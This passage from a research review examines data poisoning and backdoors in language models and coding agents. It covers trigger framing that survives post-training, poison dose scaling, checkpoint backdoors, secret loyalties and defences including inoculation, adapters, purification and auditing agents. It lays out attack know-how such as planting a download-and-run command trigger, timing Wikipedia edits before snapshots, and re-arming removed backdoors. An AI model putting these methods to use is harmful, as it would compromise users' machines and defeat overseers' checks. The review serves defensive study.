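In the dialogue version of the poison, a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The researchers wrote these dialogues in 32 chat formats, but not in the one their own models would later use. For the other version, they wrote ordinary-looking technical documents that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact about how some system works.

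The table shows the results for the stated rules when 0.1% of the text was poison. All but the last column give the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command. The last column gives the share of individual answers that contained it at the end of training. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single answers |
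|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

With the dialogues, the largest model produced the command far less often: at the end of training, it did so for 3.2% of the file-path prompts and 0.0% of the rare-string prompts. The trigger, the command, the model and the amount of poison were the same in both versions, so the frame determined whether the backdoor usually worked or hardly ever did. In the sleeper-agent experiments, by contrast, the deleted explanation of deception gave the attacker no reliable advantage.

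Hu and colleagues suggest that training on dialogues teaches the model a response, whereas training on documents teaches it a belief. Clean fine-tuning also uses dialogues, so it can easily overwrite a response to similar messages. It teaches the agent how to use tools but doesn't cover the false fact, which the model can still draw on when it chooses a command. The idea comes from earlier work at Anthropic, in which models came to believe a fact after training on invented documents that stated it.

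This explanation is plausible, but the results don't establish it. The pretrained models hadn't yet been trained on the chat format, which hides the backdoor, so the rates in that column are low for both versions. With the dialogues, the largest model's rate on file paths was already only 3.3% after fine-tuning, and it hardly changed afterwards. Fine-tuning may have overwritten the response, as the researchers think, or the model may never have connected dialogues in other formats with its own conversations. Testing the pretrained models in one of the poisoned formats could have shown which explanation is right, but the researchers report no such test. Some of the gap may also be due to variety, since the stated rules came in 50 writing styles and the dialogues in only 20.

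Backdoors planted through dialogues can also survive clean training when the behaviour is simpler. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, and then gave them clean fine-tuning and preference training. All the poison took the form of dialogues, in five chat formats that differed from the final one. A backdoor that made the model write gibberish still worked up to 100% of the time. Another, which made the model repeat its prompt and could expose private instructions, also survived, though less completely. A mismatch in chat format therefore does not by itself prevent poisoned dialogues from planting a lasting backdoor.

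Documents don't work better for every kind of poison either. The villain stories that Vetter and colleagues tested worked reliably only as instructions and responses. Those stories were meant to change the assistant's character, and no later training followed. Documents may work well for teaching a model facts but poorly for teaching it what kind of assistant it is. Nobody has compared the two frames for a broad disposition planted in pretraining.

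### What a rate of 92.7% means

The figure of 92.7% needs care, because it gives the model 32 chances at each prompt. If every answer had the same independent probability *p* of containing the command, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

This would equal 92.7% if *p* were only about 8%. The measured rate was 50.9%, so the backdoor in this case isn't weak. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of producing the command in each answer, 32 independent attempts would almost never all fail, yet they did for about 7% of prompts. The prompts must therefore differ a great deal. Those that produced the command at least once did so in 55% of answers on average.

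The rare string's results were similarly uneven, but its success rate was lower. It produced the command in 1.8% of single answers, and at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of prompts. Hu and colleagues justify the 32 attempts by noting that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, with many users. But those users would make different requests, while the experiment repeated the same one. At 1.8% per answer, 32 unrelated requests would produce the command at least once about 44% of the time, so 10.5% probably understates the risk they have in mind.

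Results also varied with the random seed, which an outsider can't choose. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the final rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

All these tests counted an answer as a success if it contained the command. The researchers did not run the commands. According to a judge model, 98.5% of those in the file-path tests and 93.7% in the rare-string tests would have worked if pasted into a command line.

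### How well the backdoor hides

Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present, so each rate is due entirely to the poisoning. The poisoned models were about as capable as the clean ones, and after post-training they never produced the command on a set of 300 ordinary command-line requests. A developer who ran only standard tests would therefore have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

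It is less certain that the file path alone sets off the backdoor. The researchers tested the path with requests to set up machines or software, and downloading and running a script is a fairly natural answer to such requests. They excluded these requests from the rare-string tests because they might have acted as triggers themselves. This could explain part of the large difference between the two triggers. The researchers also left out an obvious control, the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. The poisoned models may have learned to run the command for setup requests more generally, which would make the backdoor easier to find.

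They did show that the model hadn't memorized particular paths. After fine-tuning, the largest model's rate was 92.0% for paths that never appeared in the poison and 92.2% for paths that did.

An attacker who can place the rare string on a page the agent reads can also place a plain instruction there, an attack known as prompt injection, which needs no poisoning. The string has the advantage of looking meaningless to a filter that searches for instructions, but the researchers didn't compare the two attacks. Unlike prompt injection, the file path works even when the attacker has no access to anything the agent reads.

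### How much text the attacker needs

In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens. To test whether less would work, the researchers trained the largest model on smaller amounts of the stated rules. They used the rare string and did one training run for each amount.

| Share of the text | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
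| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The backdoor nearly disappeared when the dose fell to a tenth. The researchers stress that it never vanished, and the same model gave no such answers when the string was absent. But 0.07% is about 22 answers out of 32,000, which is too few for an attacker to rely on or to tell whether 2,500 documents really worked better than 50,000.

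Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider could realistically poison 0.1% of the pretraining data, which is 100 million tokens in a collection of 100 billion. They cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by timing edits to land just before the regular snapshots that developers download. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, so the attacker could reach about 0.27% of the total. That is an upper limit on access, and using even a third of it would mean rewriting more than 2% of the encyclopedia without anyone noticing in time. The attacker would also need more text for a larger collection, such as a billion tokens for a collection of a trillion.

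Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, so the poison never had to get past those filters. They point out that the stated rules contain no chat formatting for a filter to look for. However, a developer who searched the whole collection for repeated strings could easily notice hundreds of thousands of documents containing the same command and web address.

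### Is it the number or the percentage that matters?

Larger training sets give some protection against poisoning only if an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data rather than a fixed number of documents. Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested which is the case in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

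The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers found the same pattern for a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. They continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than their share of the data, predicted the attack's success. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly affected the attack's success.

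That last result leaves open whether a developer could weaken the backdoor by adding many more refusals of harmful requests. The clean data included such refusals, but the researchers always used as many of them as there were poisoned examples, and increased only the number of unrelated, harmless instructions.

The rough model of Phantom Transfer assumed that training lasts long enough to reach a balance. Without that assumption, it shows how both answers can be right. Suppose *n* poisoned documents are spread evenly through a collection of *N*, with *a* and *b* again standing for the strengthening and weakening effects of each poisoned and clean document. At the end of training,

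strength = [*a* × *n* / (*b* × *N*)] × (1 − e^(−*bN*))

If clean text barely weakens the backdoor, *bN* is much smaller than 1 and the strength is close to *a* × *n*, which depends only on the number of poisoned documents. At *bN* = 0.1, doubling the clean text weakens the backdoor by about 5%. If clean text strongly weakens the backdoor, *bN* is large and the strength approaches (*a*/*b*) × (*n*/*N*), which depends on the percentage of poisoned documents. At *bN* = 10, doubling the clean text halves the strength.

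A rare trigger followed by gibberish is at the first extreme, and the general preferences of Phantom Transfer are at the other. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one product over another, or assert a false claim, without any trigger, and the bias survived later training. Ordinary web text also discusses those products and facts, so the percentage of poisoned text should matter more here than for gibberish. But they varied the dose only for the gibberish attack, which survived at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

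Even a backdoor with a rare trigger may depend on the percentage of poisoned documents if the collection is large enough. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so *b* was small but not zero. Their largest collection had 260 billion tokens, and developers now train on trillions. The number of poisoned documents needed might stop being constant somewhere between those sizes.

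Some behaviours also take more examples to learn than others. Gibberish is easier to learn because any nonsense counts. Zhang and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, but it failed at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Safety training didn't cause the failure, because even before that training the models had never learned to write a coherent answer to such a request, though they did behave strangely when the trigger was present.

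Training an agent to reproduce an exact command is harder than training a model to output gibberish, and 250 documents were not enough. Hu and colleagues tried that number in five runs, across all three model sizes, and never saw the command at the end of training. This is compatible with the earlier result from Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents (roughly 200 tokens each, against 1,680) and measured the backdoor after clean post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not attempt. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, which is closer to the earlier amount in tokens, the command appeared in 0.07% of answers.

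Their other runs also don't settle whether the success of an attack on agents depends on the number or the percentage of poisoned documents. They trained each size of model on 50,000 documents containing the rare string, and this time they scaled the amount of clean text to the size of the model. The final rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. The rates should be similar if the number matters, and should fall steadily if the percentage matters, since the share of poison dropped from 0.07% to 0.01%. The results fit neither pattern, and with one run per size, chance could account for much of the difference.

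It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the main experiment, the rates rose with model size for both triggers, and the researchers expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. But they tested models with only up to 4 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues, who tested models with up to 7 billion, saw a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that repeats the prompt.

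### Downloaded datasets and checkpoints

An attacker who wants to compromise an agent can avoid most of these uncertainties by publishing something that developers download. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints, training datasets, prompt templates and software packages as possible routes of attack. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft report on coding agents, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. The report's summary doesn't mention a real attack.

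Other recent work has demonstrated this route. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and ran the models inside three popular coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The researchers chose small models because people can run them on their own computers, which makes a free download attractive.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a trigger that resembles the file paths in the pretraining experiment. AISLE, a security company, trained models to repair vulnerable code and to add one harmless extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel. The models recognize the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so the trigger needs no special word. The training data also included other operating-system kernels and other programs in the same language, which taught the models not to add the line to those.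 A model's publisher can choose such contrasting examples, whereas someone who plants web pages has to rely on whatever clean text the developer collects.

The publisher of a checkpoint can plant a backdoor without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, though other advanced agents can detect the edits. The technique, called Lazarus, involves no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*), so training-time framing plays no part in it. A Korean news report, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026), adds that nobody had observed its use in a real attack.

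Real attackers have instead targeted the software around the models. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole passwords and access tokens for cloud services as soon as Python started. "Poisoned" here means that the package contained ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes hidden code that runs when someone loads a model file from harmful behaviour in the model's parameters. Malware scanners look for the hidden code but cannot detect the harmful behaviour in the parameters.

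The text that Pliny the Liberator got into DeepSeek R1's training data weakened the model's safeguards but did not hijack an agent. For a criminal who wants access to other people's computers, a malicious package is much cheaper than half a million web pages, and it starts working the day someone installs it. Poisoned web text would suit an attacker who can wait for a model to finish training and wants to reach every agent built on it.

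## Training methods that narrow or remove the trigger

A trigger is useful to an attacker only if it still works after the developer finishes training. Several methods from 2026 try to prevent that. Some build on inoculation prompting and try to leave a narrower trigger, or none, but researchers have tested them only on flawed data that nobody had designed to defeat them. Others try to remove a backdoor already in the model, even if the developer doesn't know its trigger. Researchers tested these on backdoors they had planted themselves, but most were of standard kinds.

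### Showing the model where a trait should stop

Ordinary inoculation puts the prompt on every training example. *Don't Inoculate Everything* instead uses stratified inoculation prompting, which keeps the prompt only on bad or doubtful examples.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 helpful answers in French, 9,500 of them in capital letters, and wants the model to learn the French but not the capitals. Deleting the capitalized answers would throw away most of the French. The method has three steps:

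1. A classifier picks out the answers that it rates as almost certainly free of capitals, here the other 500. Any doubtful answer stays with the 9,500.
2. The developer adds the inoculation prompt, which asks for capitals, to the 9,500. The 500 safe answers get varied prompts that don't ask for capitals. Some are ordinary instructions, some are unrelated statements, and some tell the model *not* to use capitals.
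3. The developer repeats the safe answers until they fill a quarter of the training. If there is room for 10,000 examples, each safe answer appears about five times, and capitalized answers fill the other 7,500 places.

Training now includes French under every kind of prompt, but capitals only under the inoculation prompt. The negated prompts are included because, after ordinary inoculation, telling the model not to show a trait can bring it back.

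In the first version of *Don't Inoculate Everything*, which covered five pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, stratified inoculation reduced leakage to the level of a model trained entirely on clean data. The later version added a sixth pair, and its results were less favourable. Under a standard assistant prompt, the unwanted trait was about as rare as after clean training. Averaged over all prompts that didn't ask for the trait, leakage was well below that of ordinary inoculation but still above that of clean training. In the three experiments with harmful advice, emergent misalignment was also lower than with ordinary inoculation.

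Both the prompts and the repetition contribute. Repeating the safe answers while leaving the inoculation prompt on them helped, but less than the full method. Giving them all one standard prompt also helped on average, though a poetic style leaked more than it did with ordinary inoculation. With repetition, safe answers making up 5% of the data worked about as well as 25% or 50% without it. The safe answers also have to show the wanted trait. When they were neither French nor capitalized, the model used few capitals but also hardly any French.

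### When the classifier makes a mistake

The classifier can make two mistakes, but only one is harmful. If it wrongly flags a safe answer as unsafe, the model trains on ordinary French under a prompt with an instruction to use capitals, which slightly weakens the link between the prompt and the capitals. If it wrongly passes a capitalized answer as safe, the model trains on capitals under an ordinary prompt, which is what the developer wants to prevent.

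The researchers tested this by swapping the prompts for some answers in each group. Leakage rose substantially as more bad answers received ordinary prompts, but hardly changed as more safe answers received the inoculation prompt. The second kind of mistake affected three times as many training examples at any given error rate, so the number of changed answers doesn't explain the difference. The researchers recommend that developers use the inoculation prompt for every example they are unsure about.

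The small size of the trusted group makes this mistake worse. Suppose an attacker gets 50 bad answers past the classifier in the French example. Those answers are 0.5% of the dataset but 10% of the trusted group, and because the developer repeats that group, they make up 2.5% of the training. If the classifier instead wrongly excludes 50 safe answers from the trusted group, those answers make up only about 0.5% of the inoculated group.

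The experiments tested only random errors, but an attacker could give every bad answer that passes the classifier the same feature, such as a topic or a format. The model might then learn to show the trait only when that feature is present, as models did when Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad data with good, and ordinary tests would find little leakage. The method also offers little protection against data that looks harmless. A classifier like the judges that failed to catch Phantom Transfer would probably pass those answers too, and the developer would then train on each of them five times.

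### Weakening or locking the trigger that remains

Stratified inoculation narrows the trigger but is designed to keep the exact inoculation prompt working as a trigger. It also creates a contrast between bad examples with the prompt and good examples without it, which strengthens a trigger, according to Clarke and colleagues.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* tests two remedies. The simpler one, dilution, adds the inoculation prompt to some safe answers as well. The trait then appears under the prompt roughly in proportion to the share of bad answers that remain there. Replacing half of them with safe answers cuts the trait by about half, so dilution alone can't remove the trigger. The other remedy trains some safe answers under rewordings of the prompt. This sharply reduced the trait under other prompts that ask for it, but the exact prompt still triggered it almost as well as before.

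In the other remedy, the developer extends the inoculation prompt on the bad examples to say that the trait applies only when a particular token, the password, is present. Some safe examples get the same prompt with a wrong password, and others get it with no password. In all six experiments, the correct password brought out far more of the trait than any of nine wrong passwords or three altered versions of the right one. The correct password did little without the inoculation prompt. A company could delete the password from users' requests before they reach the model.

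This protects against users who don't know the password. Anyone who knows it and can get it past the company's filter has a precise and reliable backdoor. AISLE used similar contrasting examples to teach its models when *not* to add the planted line of code. The researchers didn't search automatically for other prompts that bring the trait back, so the results are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

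### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

A later user can type something similar to an inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues avoid this by replacing the prompt with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added parameters. They first train one adapter on examples of the bad trait alone. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

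As with a prompt, the model already shows the bad trait during training, so there is less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. If the second adapter learns to produce the trait only when the first is present, no user can restore that condition by typing.

In one experiment, the mixed data consisted of reckless advice about extreme sports translated into French. The first adapter was trained on general conversations that another model had rewritten to be misaligned, so it needed no examples about sports. Across six experiments, unrelated data like this worked about as well as data that matched the task. However, a frozen adapter with random parameters gave no protection, and one trained on the wrong trait gave only some.

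The researchers compared leakage in three experiments, using the kinds of system prompt that had brought the unwanted trait back after inoculation prompting, such as negations of the inoculation prompt. They collected 40 answers to each of 48 questions. None of these prompts became a new trigger after training with the basic adapter. Prompts that shared a keyword with the inoculation prompt slightly raised the unwanted trait in one experiment, but they did the same in the model before fine-tuning.

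They also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model and collected the prompts that produced the most harm in any of them. These prompts didn't make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original ones. The researchers call this weak evidence that the triggers are gone.

Models trained with the basic adapter also learned less of the wanted trait. Two variants that learn how strongly to apply the adapter to each token kept more of the trait but brought back some triggers, though these were still weaker than those left by prompts. The averages across all nine experiments have wide margins of error, so the size of the adapters' overall advantage is uncertain.

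Adapters also work on traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one experiment, all the training answers were in French but written in a cipher that the model couldn't use on request. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. With an adapter, the model didn't reliably learn the cipher but did learn to speak French, even though it never saw an unencoded French word in training. An attacker therefore gains less by choosing such a trait to get around inoculation. But the developer still has to know the trait well enough to train an adapter on it, which wouldn't be possible for a hidden preference for a politician the developer can't identify. The experiments also didn't test data planted to defeat the method.

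### Giving the bad behaviour its own word

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, still used a prompt but tried to base it on a word that ordinary prompts would never contain. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary to stand for a quarantine mode, then taught the model its meaning in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron on 300 million tokens of invented documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it.

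After the model had general training in conversation, the researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice under system prompts that contained the new token. They then tested it without the token. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on new requests for advice and on a broader set of tests.

| Model | System prompt in the test | Advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
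| No midtraining | Ordinary | 49% | 41% |
| Midtrained | Ordinary | 21% | 17% |
| Midtrained | Mentions "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| Midtrained | Mentions "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| Midtrained | Mentions "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts contained the new token, yet the ordinary word "quarantine" brought misalignment back to about the level of the unprotected model. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the midtrained model's rates were 0% and 2% under all four prompts, so the later misalignment wasn't simply the model obeying the prompts. A developer who blocks the special token still can't block every ordinary word with a similar meaning.

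The method was also unreliable. It worked best with 300 million tokens of documents, but with 1.8 billion, misalignment on advice rose to 38%. The researchers suspect that when the model sees so many examples of bad behaviour, it pays less attention to the condition attached to them. The same recipe didn't work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. Documents in which quarantine mode only made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the protection probably came from conditionalization.

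Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than midtraining on advice and about as well on the broader tests. Midtraining did better in one reinforcement-learning experiment, where the version with the most varied documents kept misalignment low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed to do so in at least one run. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, those instructions became a partial trigger.

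O'Brien and colleagues describe their tests as non-adversarial and assume the developer knows which stage of training contains the bad data. Their results are still relevant to an attacker because they show that documents seen early in training can affect which cue the model links to later bad examples. The false technical documents that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining also worked by describing a rule. However, the quarantine documents made up half of the midtraining text, and 10 million tokens of them had little effect, so an outsider would find the method hard to copy.

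### Training away a known trigger

Instead of trying to avoid a trigger, a developer can inoculate first and repair the model afterwards. Gautam and Shah do this with consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without some added text. They ask the inoculated model ordinary questions without the inoculation prompt and save its answers. They then put the prompt back in front of the same questions and train the model to give the saved answers. For a question *x*, a saved answer *y* and the inoculation prompt *p*, the loss is

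loss = −log P(*y* | *p*, *x*)

The experiments used three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on reckless sports advice under an inoculation prompt. With the prompt restored, the models gave misaligned answers 28.9 to 40.4% of the time. After one training pass through about 200 saved answers, the rate was close to zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced the rate only partly, so the benefit didn't come just from further training. The method also worked after fine-tuning on bad financial and medical advice.

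Adversarial training also seemed to work on the sleeper agents until the researchers tried the real trigger. Gautam and Shah already knew the real trigger, and they also tested 17 other prompts. After the repair, rewordings of the inoculation prompt and indirect requests produced misaligned answers at most 4% of the time. The main exception was the prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant, which still had a larger effect on the models trained on medical and financial advice. Some of that effect may be ordinary obedience, which can't be ruled out because the comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning.

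Consistency training takes few resources and suits developers who use inoculation, because they know the prompt they used. It is much less useful against a deliberate attacker, because a developer can't put an unknown trigger in front of the questions. If the model's ordinary answers already contain a planted preference, the method also trains the model to show that preference everywhere. Gautam and Shah tested it only on triggers left by their own inoculation.

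### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November 2026, described three new ways to disarm hidden backdoors. According to the report, they cut attack success rates in some tests from nearly 100% to between 0 and 10%. One method finds the directions in a fine-tuned adapter that carry the backdoor and removes them. Another adds several specialized blocks to the model before training, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, and switches that block off before release. This second method resembles an inoculation adapter, since in both cases the developer discards the part that holds the bad behaviour.

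The remaining method is for developers who know neither the trigger nor the behaviour and have no clean copy of the model. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (March 2026), Li and Kim make six copies of the suspicious model and plant a different backdoor in each, with its own trigger and behaviour. They also train a matching copy on the same clean data without the backdoor. The difference between the parameters of a backdoored copy and the matching copy shows what the planted backdoor changed. Any older backdoor largely cancels out because both copies have it.

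Li and Kim then score each channel, a small group of parameters, by

score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement between copies

A channel has high agreement if different backdoors push it in the same direction. The method resets the highest-scoring channels, which make up 3% of the channels in the relevant layers of a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter model. It then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples to restore its fluency.

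Tests of the method covered five standard types of attack, including one modelled on the sleeper agents. The table shows attack success rates for two Llama 2 models when the defender could change all the parameters. The first three columns of figures are averages over the five attacks.

| Model | Planted behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning only | Li and Kim | Li and Kim, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
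| 7B | Slanted sentiment | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| 13B | Slanted sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| 7B | Refusing requests | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| 13B | Refusing requests | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% | 32.3% |

In the larger model, the refusal backdoors still worked about a quarter of the time, well above the range in the news report. Some sentiment attacks had succeeded less than 5% of the time to begin with, so there was little to remove. But the method clearly weakened the backdoors much more than fine-tuning on clean data did, and the models kept most of their ability on ordinary tests.

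It is less clear that the method works for the reason the researchers give, that different backdoors share a recognizable signature. In one test, scoring channels by the size of the change alone lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10.3%, while scoring them by agreement alone lowered it only to 77.0%. Using both gave 10.7%, with a slightly smaller loss of ability. The share of channels to reset also varied between models, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether they have reset enough.

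Better evidence of shared machinery comes from Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. Like Huang and colleagues, they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away. They wanted to know why this also weakens the original. For each trigger, they measured the average change it causes in the model's internal activity *h*:

change = average of [*h*(prompt with trigger) − *h*(prompt without trigger)]

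All the backdoors made models comply with harmful requests. Two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, shifted activations in the middle and later layers in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as an odd word and a writing style, the similarity was still often 0.6 to 0.8. Removing one backdoor could therefore disrupt a mechanism that the other also uses. However, some of the similarity could arise because both triggers lead to similar harmful answers.

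The method substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoor in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. It assumes that the defender knows the attacker's goal, because the dummy backdoor has to produce the same kind of behaviour. A defender can reasonably guess that goal if it is a jailbreak, but a hidden political preference is much harder to guess. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also finds that training away one backdoor can weaken others, so a defender may not have to find each one.

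Luong and Chen (2026) found in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on clean data is notably bad at removing backdoors from a poisoned model, partly because its updates are too weak. A company that adapts a downloaded model this way can't rely on its own clean data to remove a backdoor.

Even a successful removal may not last. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) took models whose backdoors appeared to be gone and retrained them on five examples. After one pass, the attack success rate returned to 91.7–100% for most existing parameter-editing methods, including one they credit to Li and Kim. After a second pass, it was 100% for all of them. The loss in the first pass was up to 5.7 times lower than when training the backdoor from scratch, so the edited models had evidently kept much of it. Fu and Gao's own method held the rate after the second pass to 25%,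 or 43% in a larger test.

To exploit this, an attacker needs another chance to poison the model, such as a fine-tuning dataset the victim uses later. These tests used deliberately planted backdoors, so they are more relevant to security than the inoculation experiments. But the backdoors mostly paired an explicit trigger with an explicit behaviour, and Fu and Gao tested only what happens after a defence. An attacker who publishes a checkpoint could first run a known removal method on it and keep adjusting the backdoor until it survives.

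## Checking the data and auditing the model

Most removal methods work better when a developer knows the trigger or can guess the planted behaviour. Auditors try to identify both. How well they succeed depends on whether they can see the training data, the model's internals, or only its answers.

Many auditors worry most about secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization. Banerjee and Aarne rank these as the most sophisticated of three kinds of subversion. They think standard tests can catch the simplest kind, a general political bias, fairly easily. The next, a backdoor with a trigger phrase, is already feasible. A fully developed secret loyalty would need no trigger, because the model would scheme for its patron in many situations. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities for this but may soon have them.

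### When the auditor has the training data

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can see the customer's data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave all three to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to rate the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. The agent could read examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, write code and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark, for instance by adding a system prompt found in the data.

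The researchers ran eight attacks that ordinary content filters miss and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, and audited each one 20 times. The table shows the share of attack audits that raised an alarm at three false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
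| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on allowing one false alarm, which is 1% of the 100 audits of harmless jobs in each row. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the agent with all the tools detected only 6.2% of attacks. Repeating the audit helped. A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits, each using only the data and questions, detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms.

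In one attack, every training example paired a harmless request and answer with the same system prompt, which described an "absolutely obedient" assistant. The fine-tuned model looked fairly safe under ordinary prompts but complied with harmful requests when given that system prompt. The auditing agent found the prompt in the data, suspected its purpose, and confirmed it by questioning the model with the prompt included. It also identified the exact trigger of another backdoor, a "deployment" marker like the one that triggered the sleeper agents.

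A frame left in the data is therefore evidence for the defender. To tie a behaviour to a frame, the attacker usually has to repeat the frame in the training examples, so anyone who holds the data also holds the trigger. If a share *p* of the examples contains the frame, a random sample of *k* examples includes it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 3% of the examples contain a frame, a random sample of 100 will include it about 95% of the time. If only one example in a million contains it, the chance is about 0.01%. Reading samples can therefore work for a fine-tuning dataset but not for a huge collection of web text. The auditor also has to recognize the frame as worth testing.

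A prompt that only the teacher saw leaves no such evidence. Of the eight attacks, the agent detected subliminal learning least often. When it did raise an alarm, the reason was often that the repeated request for "just the numbers" looked like a way around the safeguards.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Egler and colleagues counted the educational version of the insecure-code data as harmless, but Dubiński and colleagues later found that it can leave a trigger in GPT-4.1. It isn't always clear what should count as a false alarm, because even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and a skilled auditor can get harmful answers from a model that nobody attacked.

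An attacker could also write training examples that mislead the auditing agent. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed, or might use a trigger based on meaning that the agent would miss.

### When the auditor can only ask questions

Draganov and colleagues audited Phantom Transfer models in three ways. They asked direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether anything was odd about the answers. They also wrote the opening words of an answer, for example about the model's loyalty, and had the model continue. Finally, they used Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another over several turns and a third judges the conversation.

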